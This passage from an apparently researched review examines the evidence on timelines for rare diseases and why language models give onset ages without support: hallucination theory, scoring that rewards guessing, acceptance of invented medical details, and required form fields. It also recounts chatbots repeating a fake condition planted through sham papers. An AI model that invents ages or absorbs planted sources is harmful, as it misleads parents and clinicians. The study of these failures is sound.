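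| Italian registry, 64 | gene therapy, often after another drug | cannot be estimated | about 80% of the 49 who could not sit before it |

The registry can't show how many treated children survive because it included only those who had completed two years of follow-up. A child who died in the first year would not appear in it.

Comparisons between trials and untreated groups also need care, because infants have to survive long enough to join a trial. Infants joined FIREFISH at a median age of 5.3 months, and some of the ANCHOVY infants had died or started permanent ventilation before then. Cances and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 40 ANCHOVY infants who were still under observation and free of both events at 6.1 months, the age at the first such event in the trial. The share alive without permanent ventilation at 18 months rose only from 7% to 10%, compared with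 85% in the trial.

Advisers to NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, raised another problem in *Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Treating Pre-symptomatic Spinal Muscular Atrophy*. They called simple comparisons between the gene-therapy trials and the PNCR group "not robust". The untreated infants first had symptoms at an average of 3.0 months, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 months for those in the trials. Since later onset usually means milder disease, this difference alone would make the treatment look less effective than it is. The benefit is too large for either problem to explain, but its exact size is uncertain.

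The course of treated disease depends so much on when treatment starts that no single timeline can replace the untreated one. In the Italian registry, 20 children who received the gene therapy before six months of age learned to sit, half of them at the usual age of 6 to 12 months. Another nine who received it after their first birthday also learned to sit, but none at the usual age. All five children who learned to walk had received it before six months.

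Newborn screening lets doctors start treatment even earlier. *Early spinal muscular atrophy treatment following newborn screening* covers the first 20 months of screening in Apulia, in southern Italy, where all the infants treated before they had symptoms reached their milestones on time. But starting early isn't always enough. *Early neurological signs in infants identified through neonatal screening for SMA* describes four infants who already had obvious signs at birth. All four received treatment and learned to sit, but only after nine months. One died at 33 months, and the other three were not walking when last seen, at 24 to 40 months.

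Early treatment also makes the label "type 1" harder to apply. Doctors assign the type by the age at first symptoms and the best movement a child achieves. Treatment before symptoms appear may change both, so for infants treated that early, doctors can only predict the type from the number of *SMN2* copies. According to *Onasemnogene abeparvovec for presymptomatic infants with two copies of SMN2*, two copies are 79% predictive of type 1. About a fifth of such infants would have developed another type without treatment, so even an accurate timeline for type 1 would not fit them.

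### When the question does not mention treatment

A person who asks for the natural history of SMA type 1, in the strict sense, should get the untreated figures. But a parent who asks "what happens to babies with SMA type 1?" probably wants to know what may happen to their own child, and the untreated timeline alone would seriously mislead them wherever the drugs are available.

A model can't tell from the missing word which answer the person needs. Nor can it assume that every child receives treatment, since, as Cetin, Aliciaslan and colleagues (2026) note in *Spinal muscular atrophy as a blueprint for precision therapy in neuromuscular disease*, large regional barriers still restrict access. The best answer therefore gives both courses and labels them. For example:

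> In one study of infants who did not receive drugs that change the disease, half of those whose symptoms began at one to three months had died or needed permanent ventilation by about seven months. Most infants who receive treatment survive their early years, and many learn to sit. Outcomes depend heavily on how early treatment starts.

The model's response could also include a question about whether the child has had treatment, but it should mention in the same response that treatment exists. Pane and colleagues found that children who were older when they received the gene therapy improved more slowly, so a parent who doesn't know about the drugs can delay treatment when the child needs it soon.

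In the Monarch Initiative's template, described earlier, only the line on life expectancy calls for figures with and without treatment. An agent could follow the template exactly and still give an onset, a set of stages and a progression rate without indicating whether they describe the treated or untreated course.

Treatment information goes out of date too. Cetin and colleagues report that on 24 November 2025 US regulators approved a version of the gene therapy, injected into the fluid around the spinal cord, for patients aged two and over. The earlier version was approved there only for children under two. A description written in October 2025 of the treatment options for a US three-year-old was therefore incomplete by December.

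### Adult life with a condition described in children

For many genetic conditions, the published record stops at the end of childhood. Othman and colleagues give several reasons. Most clinical geneticists also trained in paediatrics and report what they see in children. Many patients used to die before adulthood, and in some places insurance makes genetic testing harder for adults to get. The researchers therefore expected models to describe children better than adults.

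The study tested Llama-2-70b-chat and GPT-3.5, which date from 2023 or earlier and are several generations behind current models. For each of the 282 conditions, each model wrote one vignette (a short case description) of a child and one of an adult. Llama did this twice, once with text from Orphanet and GeneReviews in the prompt and once without. Three clinicians shared the grading of the 1,692 vignettes, giving each one point for being correct and another for covering the essential features.

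For the 236 conditions that affect both children and adults, GPT-3.5 and the version of Llama with reference text wrote correct vignettes 68% to 85% of the time. Contrary to expectation, the scores for children and adults did not differ significantly.

The models did worse when asked how to manage a patient's condition. Llama wrote plans for 53 conditions in which care changes with age, and only 34% of its plans for children and 26% of those for adults were both correct and complete. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 only on the ten conditions where Llama did worst. It got 70% of the children's plans and 40% of the adults' plans fully right, but with ten conditions that difference could be chance.

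These results show that even old models could write a believable vignette of an adult patient with a fairly well-known condition, but not that the models knew how those conditions progress in adults. A vignette describes one plausible person at one age, so it can be correct without any information on how many adults have a problem or when it begins. The study also left out very rare diseases, which have the least evidence about adults.

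A disease might have 40 published patients, all of them under 16 when doctors last saw them, so all 40 are censored for anything that begins in adulthood. If a model's output includes the claim that "joint problems usually begin in the thirties", the claim may be made up or may come from a related disease with older patients. Readers can't tell which, but the window is unsupported in both cases. The evidence supports saying instead that the oldest published patient was 15 and that nobody has reported what happens later.

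A time window for treated SMA type 1 can also go beyond the evidence. Apart from those who took part in trials, the first children treated from infancy are only about ten years old. The NICE advisers note that final results from a long-term study of the gene therapy are not due until December 2035. Nobody can yet have evidence on what treated patients will be like at 30, and records of untreated patients can't provide it, because so few of those infants grew up.

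### Which statement held in which year

A model can produce an outdated timeline if it has learned a medical statement but not when that statement was current. In May 2026, Guan, Jin and colleagues tested for this problem in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines, which are professional bodies' recommendations to doctors, and found 721 cases in which a newer version changed the advice. They turned each case into a multiple-choice question that named the guideline and its year. The options were the new advice, the old advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

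The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Llama-3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B. GPT-5, released in 2025, chose the new advice 71% of the time and the old advice 15% of the time. Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. A model can therefore be unreliable on guideline changes made well before its cutoff.

When the researchers changed the year in the question so that the old advice became correct, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on past guidelines from 38% to 52%. Another raised it to 44% but lowered accuracy on current guidelines by three percentage points.

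In a further test, the researchers went through the years 2000 to 2026 one at a time and asked whether the old and new statements matched the guideline in force. A model that knew the history would accept the old statement until the year of the change and the new one from then on. Guan and colleagues sorted the answers into seven patterns:

| Pattern | What the model did | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
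| Correct-Transition-Point | switched in the right year | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Wrong-Transition-Point | switched cleanly, but in the wrong year | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Only-Know-Latest | accepted only the new statement, in every year | 12.7% | 21.8% |
| Only-Know-Prior | accepted only the old statement, in every year | 0% | 5.5% |
| All-True | accepted both statements in every year | 0% | 5.5% |
| All-False | rejected both statements in every year | 0% | 0% |
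| Inconsistency | fitted none of the other patterns | 78.2% | 63.6% |

The percentages are all multiples of 1/55, so this test probably covered only 55 guideline changes, of which GPT-5 got two right. The test was also strict, since each change required 54 answers and a few stray ones may have been enough to classify an otherwise sensible set as "Inconsistency". The earlier result, with 721 questions, is stronger evidence that models have trouble matching statements to years.

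People who ask about a disease rarely name a year. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 undated questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its conclusion. The models, which were released between 2023 and January 2025 and included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave the outdated conclusion in 32% to 41% of their answers.

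Neither study covered ages or survival, but timelines are probably harder to keep current than guidelines. A new guideline has a date and explicitly replaces the previous one. A 2014 survival figure for SMA type 1 stays in the literature with no notice that newer figures exist, and it is still correct for untreated infants. A model therefore has to account for the year of the study and also report that the figure applies to untreated infants.

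Newer models still lose such details, even when given the current text. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully incorporated only 77.9% of them into its answers. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, kept outdated content in about 10% of its answers when the update changed which patients the advice applied to, compared with 3% when the update only added new advice. New treatments likewise change which patients a disease timeline applies to, since the old ages then hold only for patients who don't receive them.

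## Why language models give a time window when evidence is thin

The guideline tests measured errors about statements that appear in the medical literature. For many rare diseases, nobody has published an age at onset, but a model can still give one. Researchers have studied four possible reasons: the age is rare in the training text or missing from it, tests reward guessing, the question assumes that an answer exists, or the output format requires one. More than one can affect the same answer. Hardly any experiments asked about onset ages, so most of the evidence is indirect.

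### Ages that the training text gives once or never

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful answers. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that after pretraining alone, a model that predicts its training text well will produce some false but plausible statements, even if that text contains no errors. Researchers call these statements hallucinations.

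The proof covers arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody can work out from a rule. Anyone who knows how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523, but a stranger's birthday has to be looked up. The argument has three steps:

1. The share of statements in a sample that appear exactly once is a good estimate of how often the next statement will be new. If a fifth of the statements in a large collection appear only once, about a fifth of any further statements will be ones the collection doesn't contain.
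2. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text, has to produce new statements about that often.
3. The model has no way to tell which new statements are true, and far more of the possible ones are false. Nearly all the new statements it produces are therefore false.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data helps estimate how often a model will make errors. Those errors concern facts the model has never seen, and it may reproduce the facts it has seen once perfectly. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that appear several times. By that reasoning, a model should do better on untreated SMA type 1, whose survival figures appear in many papers, than on a disease with a single case report.

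Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to the answer "I don't know". Suppose the training text contains N statements, each answering a question such as "At what age does disease X cause its first seizure?" Let s be the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N, and let k be the number of wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate on questions of this kind satisfies

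error rate ≥ s − 2/k − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The formula assumes that the training text is free of errors and that every question has one correct answer, always written the same way. It also assumes that each correct answer is equally likely to be any of the options and has no connection with the answers to other questions.

An onset age in whole months from birth to the eighteenth birthday has 216 possible answers, 215 of them wrong. Suppose there are a million statements, and 200,000 of the questions have exactly one statement each, so s is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.9 percentage points and the third subtracts 11.8, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least 7.3% of the answers wrong. The researchers also prove that some training method would keep a calibrated model's error to about 21% in this example, so the true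 minimum is between 7.3% and about 21%.

The guarantee depends heavily on the amount of text and the number of possible answers, as these examples show for a calibrated model:

| Statements in the training text | Possible answers | Questions seen once (s) | Guaranteed minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 216 ages in months | 20% | 17.6% |
| 1 million | 216 ages in months | 20% | 7.3% |
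| 10,000 | 216 ages in months | 20% | none |
| 1 million | 8 broad age categories | 20% | none |

A million statements spread across more than 7,000 rare diseases would be about 140 per disease, and many of these diseases have fewer published patients than that. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect errors in rare-disease onset ages, but it doesn't prove a minimum error rate for them. Kalai and colleagues also use it in this looser way. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

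Experiments on small models support the link between facts seen only once in training and false statements. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models produced rose from about 0% to about 50%. The models also became less calibrated, which may explain why the share of false statements rose only half as fast.

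Miao and Kearns found the same direction of effect in versions of T5 and GPT-2 that they trained further on invented biographies. They also reduced the errors by making a model less calibrated. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, T5-Small's rate of false statements fell by about 40%. In GPT-2, late repetition raised the rate, but early repetition lowered it by 8% to 10%. These models are very small by 2026 standards, and the researchers chose the biographies' contents at random, so no model could have guessed them from a pattern.

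Onset ages follow patterns. If a disease belongs to a family of enzyme deficiencies that usually begin in infancy, infancy is a better guess than adolescence. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that the original theorem ignores such patterns by treating all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Their version singles out a group of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among the candidates a model produces, the expected ratio of true to false statements then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 25% chance of being true, the model produces on average one true statement for every three false ones.

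They then trained models on materials science and genomics data and asked for results published only after the models' training cutoffs. Models trained with more facts that appeared only once in the data found more of these results. A model's guess about a disease's age of onset could likewise be right more often than the original theorem suggests, especially if the answer is a broad category. If the answer also included the fact that the age came from related diseases, a parent could judge the inference.

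The rare-disease study by Groza and colleagues also seems to count against the rare-facts argument. They found no meaningful correlation between how common a disease is and how closely the models' feature lists matched Orphanet's. The models did about as well on Leydig-cell hypoplasia, which is ultra-rare, as on tuberous sclerosis complex, which is much more common. Groza and colleagues conclude that models do not simply reflect how often the web mentions a disease.

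However, the theorem is about the number of statements in the training text, which Groza and colleagues did not measure. Prevalence measures how common a disease is, and biologists may write many papers about a disease that affects a few dozen people. The researchers also expect models to do worse on recently defined diseases, which have had less time to appear in the training text.

### Tests that reward guessing

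The theorem applies to a model before post-training, and developers could in principle train the model to answer "I don't know" whenever it lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages that answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score.

They propose choosing a confidence level t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" still scores 0. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

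p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining only when the expected score is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is higher than t. When t is 0, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining.

| Confidence level t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
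|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Suppose two models take a test on the onset ages of 100 diseases, and each answers 60 correctly. The first abstains on the remaining 40. The second guesses, and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. Under the usual scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, the second model wins by 70 points to 60. If t is 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so the first model still scores 60 and the second scores −20.

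Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer that contains invented details under its marking guide. Giving a model search tools doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores best when the search finds nothing. This matters for research agents that compile disease descriptions, since a search for the onset of an ultra-rare disease may well find nothing.

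Questions about ages can be answered more broadly, an option the scoring rule leaves out. A model may be 30% confident that a disease begins between 4 and 6 years of age and 95% confident that it begins in childhood. With t at 0.75, the narrow answer loses points on average and the broad one gains them, provided the grader accepts "childhood". If the grader requires an age in years, the broad answer is marked wrong and the narrow one scores better on average. If the grader accepts any range that contains the right age, even "between birth and 90" gets full marks.

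This argument shows what a model should do to get the best score, but not that scoring is why models guess. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Some observations fit the argument. GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after post-training. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, even though the prompt asked for an answer only "if you know". But post-training also involves human ratings and other methods, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge can reduce errors. Nobody has isolated the effect of the scoring.

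### Questions that assume an answer

Someone who asks "When will the seizures start?" assumes that the child will have seizures and that somebody knows when. A good doctor might question both assumptions, but a model trained to continue text is less likely to. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". No true continuation exists, but in the training text, writers who begin a sentence this way rarely go on to say that they don't know the names.

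In 2025 a team led by Mahmud Omar, working with the Mount Sinai health system in New York, tested how language models respond to false assumptions. The team wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or test, and physicians checked them. HealthDay, a health news service, gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples of the invented details. The team gave the cases to six models, including GPT-4o, and counted how often each model repeated or elaborated on the invented detail. The rates ranged from 50% to 82%.

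The team then added a one-line caution to the prompt. In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, Omar says the warning "cut those hallucinations dramatically". According to the software company Respan, the average share of invented details that the models accepted fell from 65.9% to 44.2%, while changing the setting that controls how random a model's output is did not help. That is a useful reduction for one sentence, but the remaining rate is still high.

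Respan also describes a 2026 follow-up in *npj Digital Medicine* in which GPT-5 elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. If this second-hand account is accurate, the newer and generally more capable model did worse on this test.

None of these rates shows how the models would have done on questions without a false detail. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) included that comparison in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. Between 26 May and 2 June 2026, they put 100 orthodontics questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, none of which had search tools. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented bracket system or skull measurement.

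Allaf and Ozcan found serious errors, meaning ones that could change a patient's treatment, in 60 of 225 answers to questions with an invented element (26.7%) and in 5 of 275 answers to the other questions (1.8%). The gap is partly a product of their method, because most of the serious errors were invented treatment protocols, which the coding rules could record only for questions with an invented element. This problem doesn't affect comparisons among the questions with an invented element. Serious errors were about as common when the invented element was a detail in an otherwise realistic question (24.8%) as when the whole question was about it (29.0%).

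The share of answers that expressed any doubt about the false questions also varied by model. It was 42.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.9% for Llama 3.3, and it was below 50% for all five models.

The wording around a false claim can also affect whether a model accepts it. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation* describes a larger study in which Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts containing false health claims. The claims came from social media, hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and simulated cases. Eyal Klang, a senior researcher on the study, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that models can treat "confident medical language as true by default". A parent who pastes a confident but mistaken sentence from a clinic letter into a chatbot may therefore get an answer that builds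 on the mistake.

The best-known experiment of this kind involved an invented eye condition, bixonimania, and did not test time windows. According to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), a researcher named Thunström and her team made up the condition, posted about it on blogs in March 2024, and uploaded two fake scientific papers in late April and early May. The papers contained obvious jokes, including thanks to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation". Smithsonian Magazine reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", while Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were responses to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not mention bixonimania.

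If a question doesn't name the disease, a false assumption in the question can't explain the answer. More likely, the chatbots had picked up the planted pages, either in training or through a search. The episode is evidence that chatbots can rely on bad sources, but it doesn't provide an error rate. A model can likewise have a source for a disease's onset window without having good evidence for it.

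The invented-detail experiments are hard to apply to onset questions, mainly because rare diseases are real. Every disease has a true onset age, even if nobody has measured it. A model could become very good at spotting invented diseases and still make up an onset age for a real one. The tests also place the false detail in the user's account of a case, and a model might reasonably accept a test result that a doctor reports. A closer test would use real diseases with no published onset data, and compare a model's answers when asked for the onset age with its answers when asked neutrally to describe the same diseases.

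### Forms that require an age

Researchers often collect model answers in a fixed format so that software can load them into a database. A form might have a field called "minimum age at onset" that accepts only a whole number. If the field is required, the model has no valid way to answer "unknown".

Some software enforces the format while the model generates its answer. A model produces text in small pieces and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The software rules out the pieces that don't fit the format, and the model chooses from the rest. Suppose the model gives a probability of 70% to "unknown", 12% to "3", 10% to "2" and 8% to "5". Once the software removes "unknown", the remaining probabilities rise to 40%, 33% and 27%, and the most likely entry is 3. The database then contains an age of 3 years, with no record that the model had put most of its probability on "unknown".

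When evidence is thin, a required age field can be enough on its own to make a language model give an unsupported age. It is much less clear how often this happens, or how much making the field optional would help. No published experiment appears to have run the same model on the same diseases with the field required and then optional.

The closest evidence comes from microbiology. For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers invented 200 species names and asked 57 models how much they knew about each species. The prompt explicitly allowed the answer "NA". Even so, the models claimed some knowledge of species that don't exist in 33.6% of their answers. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%:

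| Model | Invented species it correctly treated as unknown |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 97.5% |
| Grok 4 | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8% |

Allowing models to answer "NA" almost stopped the best ones from guessing but barely helped the worst. GPT-5 almost never guessed on the bacteria prompt, even though it came out when most tests rewarded guessing, which complicates the scoring argument. Yet if the second-hand report is right, it accepted nearly two-thirds of the invented details in the patient cases. The bacteria prompt named the species openly and allowed "NA" as an answer, whereas the patient cases each included one false detail among many true ones. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that a model's behaviour on one kind of prompt is a poor guide to its behaviour on another.

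Asking a model for a list can lead it to fill the list. Groza and colleagues asked six models for the core features of 10,892 diseases, although Orphanet listed features for only 4,281 of them. The models' lists overlapped little with the curated lists, even when the researchers counted only the features that Orphanet marks as frequent. For those features, the median overlap was 0.11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.09 for GPT-4o. Every model also added causal genes that the databases did not contain.

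The researchers searched PubMed abstracts for support for the features missing from the databases. For the typical disease, they found no support for any of these features. They also checked by hand 130 features that the two commercial models had proposed in parts of the body that Orphanet did not mention for that disease, which they expected to be the most likely to be made up. But published case reports supported 42.3% of them, and another 27.0% were already in OMIM. The remaining 30.7% were invalid.

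An answer that includes details missing from the databases may still have evidence behind it, some of it in full papers that a search of abstracts would miss. Ages are a harder test than features, because a model can name a real feature and still give the wrong age for it. Groza and colleagues suggest giving more weight to features that several models propose, but they acknowledge that models trained on similar text may invent the same features. If two models give an onset window of 18 to 30 months, their agreement is weak evidence unless at least one can produce a source.

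In one 2026 test, researchers recorded no dated milestones in GPT-4.1's answers when it wasn't prompted for dates, although there are doubts about how they counted. If the result holds, some dates in disease timelines exist only because they were requested in a prompt or form. The results on invented bacteria suggest that instructing a model to indicate missing information, as the Monarch Initiative's template does, works much better with some models than with others.

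### How often a range contains the true age

Models often give a range instead of a single age. Whether this is more cautious depends on the ranges' coverage, which is how often they contain the true value. Suppose researchers ask a model for a 90% range for the median onset age of each of 40 diseases with good registry data. If the model is calibrated, about 36 of the ranges should contain the registry's median. If only 24 do, the ranges are too narrow for the model's stated confidence.

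No published study appears to have measured how often models' ranges are correct for onset ages in rare diseases. Such a study would first have to define what a range should contain. "Begins between 2 and 4 years" could be a range for the median age or a range that covers most patients, and the two can be very different. For the people with four copies of *SMN2*, that range contains the median but misses those who first had symptoms much later. A model could therefore give accurate ranges for the median and still mislead many families.

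The scoring would also have to discourage ranges that are too wide. A standard method, the interval score, adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range, and lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance between the range and the true age. If the true age is 9 years, a range of 4 to 6 scores 2 + 20 × 3 = 62, while a range of 1 to 12 scores 11. If the true age is 5, the narrow range scores 2 and the wide one still scores 11. A model gets the lowest score on average by leaving a 5% chance that the true age is below its range and a 5% chance that it is above.

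A model can also give too narrow a range using numbers from real cases. For example, it might use the youngest and oldest ages in three published cases as the onset window. Unless it also gives the number of cases, readers can't tell how likely the next patient is to fall outside that window.

A number without a source can still be correct. Allaf and Ozcan, both orthodontists, found 53 answers with several numerical claims and few or no citations that they could verify. They judged 36 of these answers to be acceptable but unsourced and 9 to contain an incorrect value, and they could not decide on the other 8. Many quantities in orthodontics have well-established values, so a model could have learned these numbers from many texts. For a disease with three published patients, there may be no established value to learn, and no expert could say with confidence whether the model's answer was acceptable.

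## Comparing models' onset ages with reference data

When a disease has well-established ages, researchers can check a model's answer against them. The comparison takes five steps:

1. Extract every dated claim from the answer.
2. Translate the disease, subtype and symptom into standard terms.
3. Convert words such as "childhood" into ages.
4. Choose a reference record that dates the same event.
5. Score how well the two ages or ranges match.

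Each step involves choices that can change the result. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a good example because it has distinct milestones. These include Gowers' sign, in which a child with weak hips and thighs gets up from the floor by pushing his hands against his legs, and later the loss of the ability to walk.

Two knowledge graphs give ages for both milestones. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a disease and a symptom. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) describes HEG-TKG, which covers six nerve and muscle diseases. ChronoMedKG, by the same lead author, covers thousands of diseases. Language models extracted most of the statements in both graphs from published papers, so these ages need checking as much as ages from a chatbot.

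### Separating and naming the claims

A model's answer might be that boys with Duchenne show Gowers' sign in early childhood, usually stop walking between 9 and 11, and develop heart disease in their teens. Each of these three claims needs its own table row with the event, the youngest and oldest ages, and the original wording. The wording is needed because "usually between 9 and 11" and "always between 9 and 11" produce the same two numbers. A phrase such as "by age 12" gives only an upper limit, so the youngest age should stay blank.

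Software can match the disease names that language models write to standard terms, but its mistakes will count against the model unless someone checks for them. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes one such program. It rejects any match that changes a numbered subtype, such as Noonan syndrome 11 for Noonan syndrome 6. Two clinical experts also sorted a sample of problem cases into invented names, matches the program had missed, names at the wrong level of detail, real diseases missing from OMIM, and formatting failures.

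Duchenne is most likely to be confused with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease caused by variants in the same gene. ChronoMedKG puts the start of heart disease at 10 to 18 years in Duchenne and 20 to 40 in Becker, so comparing a good answer with the wrong disease could make it look wrong by at least a decade.

### Turning words into ages

Some descriptions of onset convert easily to ages in years. ChronoMedKG's range for heart disease in Becker muscular dystrophy comes from a paper that puts onset "in the third to fourth decade". Decades have fixed boundaries, so ages 20 to 40 is a fair translation.

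Sources differ on which ages a life stage covers. Orphanet defines childhood onset as 2 to 11 years, according to Qeios' *Childhood* (2020). HPO's category of the same name covers 1 to 5 years, according to Disease Ontology's *Childhood onset*. *KCNV2-Associated Retinopathy*, a clinical study of an inherited eye disease, defines "early childhood" as 3 to 8 years. *The value of age of onset and family history as predictors*, a Swedish study of similar diseases, entered an onset age of exactly 7 years for all 33 patients whose records gave only "childhood onset".

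| Where the phrase appears | Phrase | Age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Orphanet | childhood | 2–11 |
| HPO | childhood onset | 1–5 |
| ChronoMedKG, conversion table for an audit | childhood | 1–11 |
| ChronoMedKG, example on Marfan syndrome | childhood | 5–12 |
| Swedish eye study | childhood onset | 7 |
| *KCNV2-Associated Retinopathy* | early childhood | 3–8 |
| HEG-TKG, main text | early childhood | 2–6 |
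| HEG-TKG, figure | early childhood | 1–5 |

"Late onset" is even less reliable. In HPO it means onset after the age of 60, but in Leigh syndrome, a severe inherited brain disease, it traditionally means onset between the ages of 2 and 16, according to *Generative AI Accelerates Genotype–Phenotype Characterization of a 1600-Case Leigh Syndrome Virtual Cohort*. A program that used HPO's definition for every disease would wrongly record these childhood cases as starting after 60.

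The same problem affects the reference range for Duchenne. Ahmed and colleagues give Orphadata's range as 1 to 5 years, but Orphadata records onset in words, according to its guide, *Data Schemas*. The NIH's GARD record, *Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, lists the onset as "Childhood" and cites Orphanet as its source. HPO defines childhood onset as 1 to 5 years, so someone probably converted Orphanet's word using HPO's numbers. Orphanet's own definition would give a range of 2 to 11 years.

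A model that put the first symptoms at 6 to 8 years would fail against a reference range of 1 to 5 years but pass against Orphanet's range of 2 to 11. Other references suggest that 6 to 8 is too late. Genomics Education Programme's *Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, from the English health service, gives a mean onset age of two to three years. MedlinePlus, a US government health site, says the first symptoms mostly appear before the age of 6 and sometimes in infancy. Orphanet's wider range is faithful to the source, but it is therefore poor at catching wrong answers.

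Duchenne may not be the only disease affected. Another example in the ChronoMedKG paper gives an Orphadata range of 5 to 15 years and labels it "juvenile". That label is an HPO category, and Mondo defines it with the same ages, while Orphadata uses "adolescence".

### Choosing the reference record

The reference must give an age for the same event as the model's claim, so Orphanet's onset category can't be used for any milestone after the first symptom. HPOA is sometimes more specific. *Prenatal phenotyping*, by contributors to HPO, explains that HPOA's onset entries can apply to a single feature as well as to a whole disease.

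Orphanet can also list several life stages for one disease. *TREAT*, which describes how researchers chose genes for newborn screening, used the earliest stage when Orphanet gave a span from newborn to adult. That makes sense for screening, which aims to find children who could fall ill early, but using the earliest stage as a reference for onset would count a correct adult age as wrong. By contrast, Qeios' *All ages* (2020) defines a category that runs from birth to adulthood with no peak, so almost any answer would agree with it.

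The reference data may themselves be wrong. *The Occurrence of 275 Rare Diseases and 47 Rare Disease Groups* (Taruscio, Vittozzi and colleagues, 2018) compared onset ages in Italy's national registry with Orphanet's for almost 300 diseases and found that they differed for about 12%. The registry is imperfect too, since the onset date was missing or inaccurate in 26% of its records. Still, a model whose onset ages differ from Orphanet's for one disease in ten matches Orphanet about as well as a national registry does.

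### Two ages for the same milestone

The two graphs give these ranges for Duchenne:

| Milestone | HEG-TKG | ChronoMedKG | Years in both ranges | Years in either range | Overlap divided by union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers' sign | 3–5 | 5–8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Loss of walking | 9–13 | 8–12 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

The last column is the Jaccard index applied to time. Its value depends on whether "3 to 5" includes the whole year in which a child is five, and so ends at the sixth birthday. Treating all four ranges this way raises the score for Gowers' sign to 1/6 (0.17) and the score for loss of walking to 4/6 (0.67). Researchers should choose one convention before they see the results.

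A score of 0 could mean that one graph is wrong, or that the two describe different things. For example, the age at which Gowers' sign first appears is lower than the average age of the boys who have it. The gap could also come from converting phrases into numbers. In an example about Gowers' sign, HEG-TKG's conversion table turns "by school age" into 5 to 7 years. The phrase sets only an upper limit on the age of onset, but the converted range adds a lower limit of five. It isn't clear whether ChronoMedKG's range of 5 to 8 arose similarly.

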